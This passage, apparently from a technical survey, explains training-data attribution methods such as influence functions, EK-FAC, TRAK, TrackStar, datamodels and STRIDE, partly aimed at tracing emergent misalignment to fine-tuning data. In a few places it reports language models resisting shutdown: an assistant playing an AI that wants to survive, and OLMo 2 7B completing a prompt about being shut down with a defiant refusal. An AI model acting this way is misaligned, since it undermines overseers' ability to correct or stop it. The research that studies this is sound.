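where J_i contains the derivatives of the model's outputs on example i with respect to the weights, and H_i^out the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G leaves out the curvature of the outputs themselves as functions of the weights. As *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains, the omitted part is the one that can be negative. For the usual next-token loss, the eigenvalues of G are positive or zero. Hong and colleagues note that the omitted part is negligible once the model predicts nearly every training example well, so the replacement does most damage early in training.

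Damping adds λI, which increases the curvature by a positive number λ in every direction so that no eigenvalue is zero. The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the example with A and B, λ = 1 leaves A's score at about 0.1 but halves B's to 1. The order changes at λ = 23.75, and at λ = 100 A is ahead again, with a score of 0.05 to B's 0.02. As λ increases, the ranking approaches that of the plain inner product, so researchers need to report λ and check whether their top examples depend on it.

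### What the damped formula estimates

Damping has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the training objective, where θˢ stands for the weights at which training stopped. The damped formula is therefore no longer an estimate of what retraining would do. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what it estimates instead and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

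$$\theta^s(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon \, \ell(\theta, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

D_i measures how far the model's predictions on training example i have moved. It is a Bregman divergence: if L is the loss written as a function of the outputs y, and yˢ are the outputs at θˢ, then

$$D = L(y) - L(y^s) - \nabla L(y^s) \cdot (y - y^s)$$

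The Bregman divergence is the amount by which the loss exceeds its tangent at the old outputs. For next-token prediction, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predictions from the old ones, so it does not depend on the correct tokens. With ε = −1/N, the PBRF therefore describes a model that is worse at predicting z but whose other predictions and weights stay as close as possible to the original ones.

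The divergences and the squared distance are never negative, and they are all zero at θˢ. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out, this makes θˢ a minimum at ε = 0 even if training stopped early. The second derivatives there are G + λI, so the earlier derivation goes through again:

$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\varepsilon} = -(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(\theta^s, z)$$

*Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation to the original influence function. The formula is exact only for the slope at ε = 0, so it still gives a straight-line estimate of the effect of removing a whole example, as it did for the four numbers.

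Suppose training on those numbers had stopped at θ = 3, on its way to 4. Retraining to the minimum without the 10 would end at 2, a shift of −1 that combines +1 from training for longer with −2 from removing the 10. With no damping, the PBRF shifts by −2.33 and the influence function predicts −1.75. Both are quite far from −1, but they exclude the effect of the extra training, which has nothing to do with the 10.

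Bae and colleagues divided the gap between the formula and actual retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. Retraining usually starts from fresh weights instead of the trained ones, has no penalty for moving away from the trained weights, and continues to reduce the loss on the other examples. The other two parts are calculation errors, one from the straight-line estimate and one from inverting the matrix only approximately. For most of the networks they tested, the calculation errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts.

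They also trained five image classifiers on handwritten digits, deleted 20 random examples one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
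| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, each correlation with retraining is noisy, but the PBRF's advantage is too large to be chance. The results are slightly worse for rankings, which attribution mostly uses. The rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.99 for two of the networks but 0.77 for VGG13, 0.76 for ResNet-20 and 0.52 for LeNet. In a two-layer language model, the gap came mainly from stopping training early.

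Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, not the effect of retraining, as people assume. This is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. But someone deciding what data to delete needs to know what retraining would do, and has to test that separately. Later research has nonetheless adopted the PBRF as a standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends it to groups of examples and judges estimates against it rather than against retraining. A method can therefore do well by this standard without having been compared with a retrained model.

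### EK-FAC step by step

For a model with m weights, G has m² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of m³ operations, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) points out. The block of G for a single 12,288 × 12,288 weight matrix has about 23 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided forming G by using an iterative algorithm called LiSSA to approximate the product of its inverse with a gradient. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every behaviour measure.

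Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018 to speed up training, replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert. It first simplifies G by ignoring any curvature that links one of the model's weight matrices with another, which leaves a separate block for each weight matrix.

#### Covariances and their Kronecker product

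One runs training text through the model and, for each weight matrix, records the matrix's input a and the gradient g of the loss with respect to its output at every token. The gradient for the weight matrix is then gaᵀ. The loss uses next tokens sampled from the model's predictions instead of the tokens in the text, because only sampled tokens give averages that equal G.

The averages needed are the covariance of the inputs, C, and the covariance of the output gradients, S (in both cases without subtracting the mean):

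$$C = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top], \qquad G_{\text{block}} \approx C \otimes S$$

The Kronecker product C ⊗ S is the matrix formed by replacing each entry of C with that entry times S. If the weight matrix has M inputs and P outputs, C ⊗ S has MP rows and MP columns, but storing C and S is enough. The approximation would be exact if the inputs and output gradients were statistically independent. In real networks they are not, since an input pattern that produces strong activations may also tend to produce large errors.

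#### Eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues

The next step decomposes the two covariances into C = Q_CΛ_CQ_Cᵀ and S = Q_SΛ_SQ_Sᵀ. The eigenvectors of C ⊗ S are the Kronecker products of an eigenvector of C and an eigenvector of S, and its eigenvalues are the products of the corresponding eigenvalues of C and S. Stopping here gives K-FAC, an older method by James Martens and Roger Grosse.

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along them again, as the average squared size of the gradient in each direction:

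$$\Lambda = \mathbb{E}\big[ (Q_S^\top \, g a^\top \, Q_C)^2 \big]$$

The squaring applies to each entry separately, so Λ is a table with one curvature for each direction. In a language model, each weight matrix processes every token of a text, so its gradient is a sum over tokens. Grosse and colleagues computed C and S as if the tokens were independent, but computed Λ from the full summed gradients, so the curvatures account for connections between tokens.

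A layer with two inputs and one output shows what the correction does. In half of the cases, the first input is 2, the second is 0 and the output gradient is 3 or −3. In the other half, the first input is 0, the second is 1 and the output gradient is 2 or −2. Then C = diag(2, 0.5) and S = 6.5, so K-FAC gives the curvatures 13 and 3.25. The true values are ½ · 4 · 9 = 18 and ½ · 1 · 4 = 2. EK-FAC finds these exactly because the directions are already right in this example, but the correction could not rotate them if they were wrong.

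#### Damping, inversion and scoring

Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the mean corrected eigenvalue, which makes it 1 in this small layer. Let V be the gradient of f arranged in the shape of the weight matrix. The damped inverse applied to V is

$$\tilde V = Q_S \big[ (Q_S^\top V Q_C) \oslash (\Lambda + \lambda) \big] Q_C^\top$$

where ⊘ means dividing entry by entry. An example's score is the inner product of Ṽ with the gradient of its log-probability, added up over all the weight matrices. Because the sum has one term for each matrix, it also shows which layers the influence passes through.

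Suppose the gradient of f in the small layer is (1, 1), and examples A and B have the same gradients as before, (10, 0) and (0, 2). With K-FAC's eigenvalues and the same damping, A scores 10/14 = 0.71 and B scores 2/4.25 = 0.47. With the corrected eigenvalues, A scores 10/19 = 0.53 and B scores 2/3 = 0.67, so B now ranks above A.

Multiplying the gradient of f by the inverse first saves computation, because the result can be reused for the inner product with each training gradient. EK-FAC stores M² + P² + MP numbers for each M × P weight matrix. This is 3 times the number of weights in a square matrix and 5.25 times the number in a matrix with one side four times as long as the other, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. The 12,288 × 12,288 matrix would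 need about 450 million numbers instead of 23 quadrillion.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* used the software package kronfluence, which computes C, S and Λ in a first stage and the scores in a second. The first stage is worth running only for people who need many scores. The choice of text for that stage also affects the scores.

#### How much the approximations cost

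Hong and colleagues tested each simplification on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, where they could compute the full Hessian and retrain thousands of times. More accurate estimates of the curvature generally gave better attribution. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by the version with separate blocks, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Dropping the eigenvalue correction accounted for 41 to 60% of the total error in curvature, depending on how long the network had trained.

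A small error in curvature can cause most of the loss in attribution quality. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with G caused under 4% of the curvature error but about 72% of the loss in quality. After 1,000 passes, it caused 5% of the loss. This might matter for emergent misalignment because fine-tuning often makes only a few passes, but a fine-tuned language model starts from a much better position than the new digit classifier in this experiment.

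Sindlinger and colleagues, by contrast, found that the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution in the GPT-2-type models they trained, and they used plain K-FAC. However, they had compressed the gradients first, which could have removed the correction's advantage. No one has shown how much each simplification worsens attribution in a model with billions of weights.

### Models with up to 52 billion parameters

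Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million weights. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. They included only the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the model's weights, and treated all other weights as fixed.

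Even with EK-FAC, computing the gradient of every pre-training text takes about as much compute as pre-training itself, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues used two methods to reduce this work. The first was to search only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this biases the results towards shared wording. The second was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time. To fit the queries' gradients in memory, they compressed each gradient matrix to rank 32, which hardly changed the scores. They then scanned at least 10 million texts of 512 tokens, still only a fraction of the pre-training data.

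"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its estimates against the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster when there were several queries, and both were more accurate than the plain inner product. The texts that the inner product ranked highest for the 810-million-parameter model had no noticeable connection with the queries. The paper did not run this check on the three larger models.

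#### From wording to meaning

As with the answer about being shut down, the texts that influenced other answers were more abstractly related to them in larger models. One query was an answer in which an AI assistant refused to trade harmlessness for helpfulness, warning of "a race to the bottom". A highly influential text for the 810-million-parameter model was a comment about parody and misinformation that contained the same phrase, while for the 52-billion-parameter model it was a discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives.

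Another query was the correct solution to the school problem about a girl selling clips. The text shown for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over clips that held up a lift. For the largest model, a worked trigonometry problem ranked first and an explanation of how to average people's numbers of friends ranked second. When the query was a comic answer about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, all the top 50 texts for the smallest model contained keywords from it, such as the band name Nickelback. The top 50 for the largest model included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

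Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for two English queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and rose with model size. The result is harder to explain by shared wording than the others, though it rests on only two queries.

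The trend has exceptions. For simple facts, such as which index measures inflation, even the smallest model's most influential texts often contained the relevant information. In the larger models, influence still depended heavily on word order. When a model completed a sentence about the first President of the United States with "George Washington", texts that mentioned the first President and then the name had a strong influence, but texts that gave the name first had almost none.

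The examples themselves call for caution because Grosse and colleagues selected them. They usually skipped texts whose influence came from a few tokens, since these often looked irrelevant, and they could not tell whether such scores were errors or real influence. Some of the texts they display ranked second or third and were chosen because they were interesting. The evidence for the overall trend therefore comes mostly from reading selected lists, although it is consistent across many kinds of query.

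#### How influence was spread

For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but no single text dominated. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a text would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries plotted had a text with a score above 1. This resembles the later result for bad career advice, where examples contributed unequally but hardly any were necessary. Famous quotations were a useful test of the method, and the top texts always contained the quoted passage.

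On average, influence was spread evenly over the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the influence from the middle third of the layers, the top-ranked texts had the most abstract connections to the query. The top-ranked texts for the lower and upper layers tended to share words with the query. Many earlier studies scored examples using only the final layer to save time, which would miss many of the abstract connections.

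When the assistant played a role, such as an AI that wants to survive, the most influential texts mostly showed or described similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence of imitation rather than planning. However, the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the researchers computed influence in smaller models that had only been pre-trained. The scores can therefore help explain how pre-training made such answers possible, but not why the assistant gave them after fine-tuning.

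### Extending the formula to several training stages

Anthropic named fine-tuning as the next step for this research in 2023, and Bao and colleagues later derived a formula for the influence of a pre-training example on a fine-tuned model. They assume that fine-tuning finds weights that do well on the new data while staying close to the pre-trained weights θ_pt:

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \|\theta - \theta_{\text{pt}}\|^2$$

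Here L_ft is the average loss on the fine-tuning data, and α sets how strongly the weights stay near their starting point. Reweighting a pre-training example z by ε moves θ_pt by −εH_pt⁻¹∇ℓ(θ_pt, z), as before. That in turn moves the minimum of the fine-tuning objective. Setting its gradient to zero and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{\text{ft}}}{d\varepsilon} = \alpha \, (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1} \, \frac{d\theta_{\text{pt}}}{d\varepsilon}$$

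and therefore

$$I_f(z) = -\alpha \, \nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{pt}}, z)$$

Bao and colleagues omit the minus sign and the leading α from the formula. The α is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss is flat, the pre-training example keeps its whole effect. Where the loss has curvature 9α, only a tenth of the effect remains, because the fine-tuning data largely determines the weights in that direction. In practice, one replaces both Hessians with damped EK-FAC approximations, computed separately for each stage.

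The penalty is an assumption added afterwards, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. Fine-tuning stays near the pre-trained weights only because it is short and uses a low learning rate, so α has no true value. Bao and colleagues report that their formula traced facts to pre-training texts better than the single-stage version did. They applied it to dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-tuned model with about 3 billion weights.

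To limit computation, they scored only the pre-training texts closest in meaning to the query, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. This makes sense for facts, since the text a model learns a fact from usually contains that fact. For emergent misalignment, where the training data need not resemble the behaviour, this filter could discard the texts that caused the behaviour before they are scored.

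## Cheaper and different ways to score examples

With EK-FAC, the influence function requires a compute-intensive curvature estimate and a gradient for every candidate example, and it uses only the final weights. Most alternatives reduce the computation by dropping or compressing part of the formula. Some also measure something different, such as an example's effect during the actual training run or how much it would matter in a smaller dataset.

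### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The gradient method that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian and scores an example z by −∇f(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ, z) at the final weights. This is the one-step formula without the learning rate, so it estimates what one more training step on z would do to the behaviour. Examples with long gradients tend to score highest whatever the query, so many researchers use cosine similarity instead. Examples A and B from earlier had inner products of 10 and 2, but both have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

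The final weights can be a bad place to compare gradients. By then the model may predict an example so well that its loss gradient has almost vanished, even if the example changed the model a great deal in the first hundred steps. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up the one-step effects over the whole run. Since hardly anyone saves the weights after every step, the practical version uses a handful of checkpoints θ_c with their learning rates η_c:

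$$T_f(z) = -\sum_c \eta_c \, \nabla f(\theta_c) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_c, z)$$

TracIn treats the training example z as if training had used it once near each checkpoint. Using ten checkpoints takes ten times as much compute as gradient similarity. TracIn suits someone who has checkpoints from early in fine-tuning and wants to know which examples moved the model towards the behaviour, but it ignores how later training steps changed that effect.

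### SOURCE and MAGIC

A toy training run shows how much the later steps can matter. It uses the same one-weight model, whose loss on a number x is (θ − x)². The model trains on one number at a time with a learning rate of 0.25, so each step moves θ halfway towards the number. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses 1, 2 and 3 in that order, with the 10 either before or after them.

| | The 10 comes first | The 10 comes last |
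|---|---|---|
| Final weight | 2.75 | 6.06 |
| Final weight without the step on the 10 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| True contribution of the 10 | 0.63 | 3.94 |
| TracIn, using every step | 5 | 3.94 |
| Influence function at the final weight | 1.81 | 0.98 |

TracIn correctly measures the first step's change to the weight as 5, but each of the next three steps halved that change. The influence function uses only the final weight, so it cannot account for the order, and here it ranks the two cases the wrong way round.

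Unrolling corrects this by following each change through the rest of the run. If ε is extra weight on z whenever training uses it, then for plain gradient descent

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon} = -\sum_{t} \eta_t \, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t+1} H_{t+1}) \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

where the sum covers the steps that use z and H_k is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step k. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the change. In the toy run every factor is 1 − 0.25 · 2 = ½, and three of them reduce the 5 to 0.63.

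SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes this product affordable by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and the average gradients as constant within each. In a direction with curvature κ, the effects of K steps then add up to

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta\kappa)^K}{\kappa}$$

where the influence function would have 1/κ. With 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.001, a direction with curvature 100 gets 0.01 from either expression. A direction with curvature 0.1 gets 0.95 instead of 10, because the run was too short for the weights to settle there. Even at zero curvature the value is only ηK = 1, so the finite length of training has much the same effect as damping.

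SOURCE needs checkpoints and a curvature estimate, such as EK-FAC, for every segment of training. It is a sensible choice when training stopped early or had several stages.

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, calculates the derivative exactly for one specific training run with a fixed random seed. It starts with the gradient of f at the last step and works backwards, multiplying by each step's factor. At each step it also takes the inner product of the result with the gradients of the examples in that batch, so a single backward pass scores the entire training set. MAGIC has to recompute the weights at each step from saved checkpoints, and each new behaviour measure requires another pass, which takes several times as much compute as the training run. This makes it impractical for pre-training but feasible for fine-tuning on 6,000 examples.

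Even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing an example, and only for one seed. MAGIC cannot show whether another seed would have produced the behaviour through different examples.

### Projected gradients: TRAK and TrackStar

Storing the training gradients greatly reduces the computation needed to score many queries, but one gradient for a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes, and 6,000 of them would fill 168 terabytes. Random projection multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix P, leaving a vector with only k entries. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that inner products between the short vectors stay close to the original ones, apart from a common scale. With k = 4,096, the 6,000 gradients take up about 49 megabytes.

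This adds an error of around 1/√k to a cosine similarity, or 0.016 for k = 4,096. That hardly matters for gradients that clearly point the same way. But the two cosines that Nadaf compared at the first step of fine-tuning differed by only about 0.004, so an error of this size could easily reverse their order.

#### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use projected gradients to turn a network into a logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already had a good approximation to the leave-one-out effect. They take the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), and replace it with its tangent at the trained weights. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the log-odds. If φ_i is the projected gradient for training example i, φ(q) is the one for the query, and Φ is the matrix whose rows are all the φ_i,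 the score is

$$\tau_i = \phi(q)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \, (1 - p_i)$$

The matrix ΦᵀΦ has only k rows and columns, so it is easy to invert. It replaces the Hessian, and Park and colleagues note that the same formula follows from the influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix. The factor 1 − p_i appears because an example that the model already predicts well has little effect on the weights. This factor is 0.01 when p_i = 0.99 and 0.5 when p_i = 0.5.

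TRAK then repeats the calculation for several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and averages the results to reduce the effect of differences between seeds, which the data cannot explain. Finally, it moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. Checkpoints from a single run can replace the separate models when training them would take too much computation. On image classifiers and a small language model fine-tuned for classification, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels (described below) and used less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

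*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically. The error from the tangent approximation can be as large as the influence itself, so TRAK's exact ranking is unreliable, although TRAK still separates examples with a large influence from those with a small one. In the paper's bounds, projecting d weights to k dimensions multiplies large influences by about k/d and small ones by about √(k/d). If k is 1% of d, the large scores shrink a hundredfold and the small ones only tenfold, which narrows the gap between them.

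The main theorems of Tong and colleagues assume more training examples than weights. Fine-tuning billions of weights on 6,000 examples is the opposite case, and the paper gives only a preliminary analysis of it. Until there is a fuller analysis, it seems wise to treat TRAK's output as a group of likely candidates and not to rely on the difference between the third-ranked example and the tenth.

#### TrackStar

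A single random matrix that projects 151 million weights to 4,096 dimensions would have about 618 billion entries. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) explain in *Influcoder* that TrackStar and a related method, LoGra, avoid this by projecting each weight matrix's gradient from both sides. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, two random 64 × 12,288 matrices, with 1.6 million entries in total, reduce the gradient to 64 × 64, which is also 4,096 numbers. The gradient at one token is gaᵀ, so LoGra can project g and a separately without forming the full gradient.

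Tyler Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar for pre-training data (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). It rescales each gradient using the optimiser's record of typical squared gradients, projects it, and stores the result in an index. It then corrects these vectors using an approximate Hessian R, computed in one pass over the data, and scales them to length one so that only their direction affects the ranking. Each example's score is its inner product with the query.

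The resources TrackStar needs grow in proportion to model size and dataset size. Chang and colleagues applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and scored all 365 million passages of its pre-training corpus, without the filter for shared words that Grosse and colleagues used. However, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports storage of up to 87 terabytes, or around 240 kilobytes per passage. TrackStar makes sense for a team that will ask many questions about one large corpus.

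### Scoring without a gradient for every example

The one-step formula is symmetric, so to first order, a training step on example z changes the loss on an output q by as much as a step on q changes the loss on z. We can therefore train on q and measure how much the loss changes on each training example, without computing gradients for those examples.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take ten gradient steps that make the output more likely and, starting again from the trained model, ten that make it less likely. They divide each gradient by a rough estimate of the curvature in each weight, then rank the training examples by the absolute difference in loss between the two resulting models. Using both models worked better than using either alone, possibly because equal and opposite steps cancel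 the second-order error.

The method needs two passes over the training data for each query, but no stored index. It takes an absolute value, which discards the sign, so an example that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely. The sign therefore matters when looking for the cause of harmful answers. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method only on small GPT-2-type models, and the larger of their two datasets had 230 million tokens.

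Influcoder replaces the target model with a small text encoder that approximates its gradient similarities. Kachler and colleagues calculate the cosines between the LoRA gradients of a sample of training examples and queries. They then train the encoder to turn each text into a vector so that the cosines between vectors match those between gradients. The training loss has one term for overall correlation and another for getting the top of each query's ranking right. After training, scoring an example takes one pass through the encoder.

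With Qwen3-4B as the target, an encoder with 68 million weights scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGra on the same model and 18 times as fast as LoGra on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. After training on about 300 samples, it matched the target's rankings better than gradients from smaller Qwen models did. Including setup, the encoder became faster than LESS on the 1.7B model after 7,100 examples and faster than LoGra after 25,000. An emergent misalignment dataset of 6,000 examples is too small for the encoder to save time over either method.

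Kachler and colleagues also ran two versions of a search for 66 toxic conversations hidden among 10,000 ordinary ones. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one.

| Method | First version | Second version | Scoring time, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.714 | 126 s, plus 247 s for setup |
| The same kind of encoder, untrained | 0.544 | 0.554 | 126 s |
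| LESS | 0.659 | 0.758 | 4,801 s |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 0.689 | 1,373 s |

The untrained encoder already does fairly well because toxic conversations resemble one another. Vulnerable code does not resemble praise for a dictator, so the encoder could link the two only by learning the connection from gradients. Kachler and colleagues report that accuracy drops significantly on unfamiliar kinds of data. Even an encoder that reproduced gradient similarity perfectly would not correct for curvature.

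### Datamodels

The methods so far predict the effect of data from one or a few trained models. A datamodel, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures it by retraining. One trains a model on each of m random subsets of the data, records the behaviour measure f_j for each, and fits a regression that predicts the measure from the list of examples included:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( \sum_{i \in S_j} w_i - f_j \Big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

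S_j is the j-th subset, and w_i is the score of example i. The last term, λ times the sum of the absolute scores, sets most scores to zero.

The model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 is small enough to train on all six possible pairs. This gives the weights 1.5, 2, 5.5, 2.5, 6 and 6.5, and the regression with λ = 0 then gives the scores 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5. The 1 gets a positive score although it lowers the mean. Since every subset has the same size, only the differences between scores are informative. The scores of the 10 and the 1 differ by 4.5, which is how much the weight rises when the 10 replaces the 1.

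A datamodel's results depend partly on the size of the subsets. In the earlier case of ten near-copies, any one copy is enough to produce the effect, so a given copy makes a difference only if the other nine are absent. That happens in about one in 500 subsets with half the data, and in 39% of subsets with a tenth of the data. For the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied, a random 5% of the data had about the same effect as all of it, so a datamodel would probably need very small subsets to show which examples can start the behaviour.

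Park and colleagues estimate that accurate scores can require tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. If one fine-tuning run takes ten minutes, 10,000 runs take 69 days on one processor. Datamodels are therefore practical for small models and short fine-tuning runs, where they are most useful as a standard for judging methods that need less compute.

### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subsets and the regression but replaces each retrained model with a small correction to the original one. A shared network compresses the activations at one layer to r numbers, and each subset k has its own matrix a_k that turns these numbers into a change in the model's output scores. *STRIDE* trains all the corrections together so that correction k improves predictions on the texts in subset k, leaves predictions on other texts nearly unchanged, and has effects that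 add up across examples.

For a new query, STRIDE applies each correction, records how much the loss on the query falls, and looks for a small set of examples that explains the results. This works like group testing for a disease. If seven examples are in the subsets {4, 5, 6, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {1, 3, 5, 7}, and the three corrections lower the loss by 0.4, 0 and 0.4, then example 5 with an influence of 0.4 explains all three results. Examples 1 and 4 with 0.4 each would also explain them, but STRIDE penalises the total size of the scores, so it chooses example 5 alone.

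Dagli and colleagues calculate that measurements from 1,000 subsets, drawn from about 11.4 million examples, are enough to recover around 50 influential examples. But in the 22-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the most influential 1% of texts supplied at most about half of the positive influence. One percent of 11.4 million is 114,000 examples. If influence is similarly spread out here, STRIDE will attribute to a few examples an effect that thousands produced together.

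It is also uncertain how well the corrections imitate training. The paper's introduction describes fitting them to the results of retraining, but the procedure uses no retrained models. It fits them to the subset's texts, on the assumption that changing the outputs in this way has the same side effects as training the weights, including emergent misalignment.

STRIDE took 9.9 hours for a model with 1.38 billion weights, compared with 52 hours for LoGra and 116 for AirRep, an encoder trained on the results of many small training runs. The two longer times are partly extrapolated. In tests on pre-training data, STRIDE agreed with the results of actual retraining better than the other methods did, but the average rank correlation was only 0.16 to 0.18. It beat AirRep on two of four fine-tuning datasets and lost on the other two.

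In one published example, OLMo 2 7B was given the start of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and completed it with a defiant refusal. STRIDE traced this completion to advice for federal contractors on a government shutdown, apparently because the wording was similar.

### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse Hessian with statistics from many slightly different copies of the model. Imagine a cloud of weight settings around the trained weights θ*, in which settings with a low training loss are more probable:

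$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big( -b \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, z_i) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \|\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \Big)$$

The number b sets how strongly the training loss shapes the cloud, and γ how tightly the cloud stays around θ*. Giving z slightly more weight in the loss makes settings that predict z badly less probable, so the average of f over the cloud shifts. For b = 1, the rate of this shift is exactly

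$$\text{BIF}_f(z) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big( \ell(\theta, z), \, f(\theta) \big)$$

If f tends to be high in settings where the loss on z is low, the covariance is negative and the influence is positive.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with b = 1 and γ = 0, the cloud is a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1/8. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 10 is −1.5, so the influence is 1.5, and removing the 10 should lower θ by 1.5. The ordinary influence function gave the same prediction. More generally, the leading term of the Bayesian formula is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. The remaining terms depend on how the loss and the measure curve within the cloud.

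#### Sampling the weights

To draw settings from the cloud, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. A chain of steps starts at θ*. At each step one calculates f and the loss on every candidate example, then updates the weights using a random batch of m training examples:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{s}{2} \Big( \frac{bN}{m} \sum_{k \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell(\theta, z_k) + \gamma (\theta - \theta^*) \Big) + \text{noise}$$

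The noise for each weight is an independent normal number with variance s. The gradient moves the weights towards low loss, the γ term pulls them back towards θ*, and the noise keeps them from settling. After running several chains (four chains of 500 steps in the timing experiments), one calculates the covariance between the recorded values of f and those of each example's loss. Many researchers would use the correlation instead, so that examples whose loss varies a lot do not dominate.

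The Bayesian method needs no curvature estimate, which for EK-FAC took 41 gigabytes of disk space on a model with 2.8 billion weights. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest models tested. But its 2,000 steps require 2,000 passes over every candidate example, so it loses this advantage on large datasets. It is best suited to scoring a few hundred candidates, or to finding which tokens in an example affect which tokens in an answer. On Pythia-2.8B, the token-level scores linked "She" with its French translation and "3" with "three".

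The main limitation is the sampling. The usual guarantees for Langevin dynamics may not hold for neural networks, and no one yet knows how to choose b, γ and the step size for language models. Because b and γ help define the cloud, changing them also changes the quantity being estimated. In a fine-tuning test on a language model with 14 million weights, the method predicted retraining only about half as well as EK-FAC, and worse than plain gradient similarity, even with the best settings from a wide search. For now, it would be unwise to use the method alone on a fine-tuned language model.

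#### Without the training data

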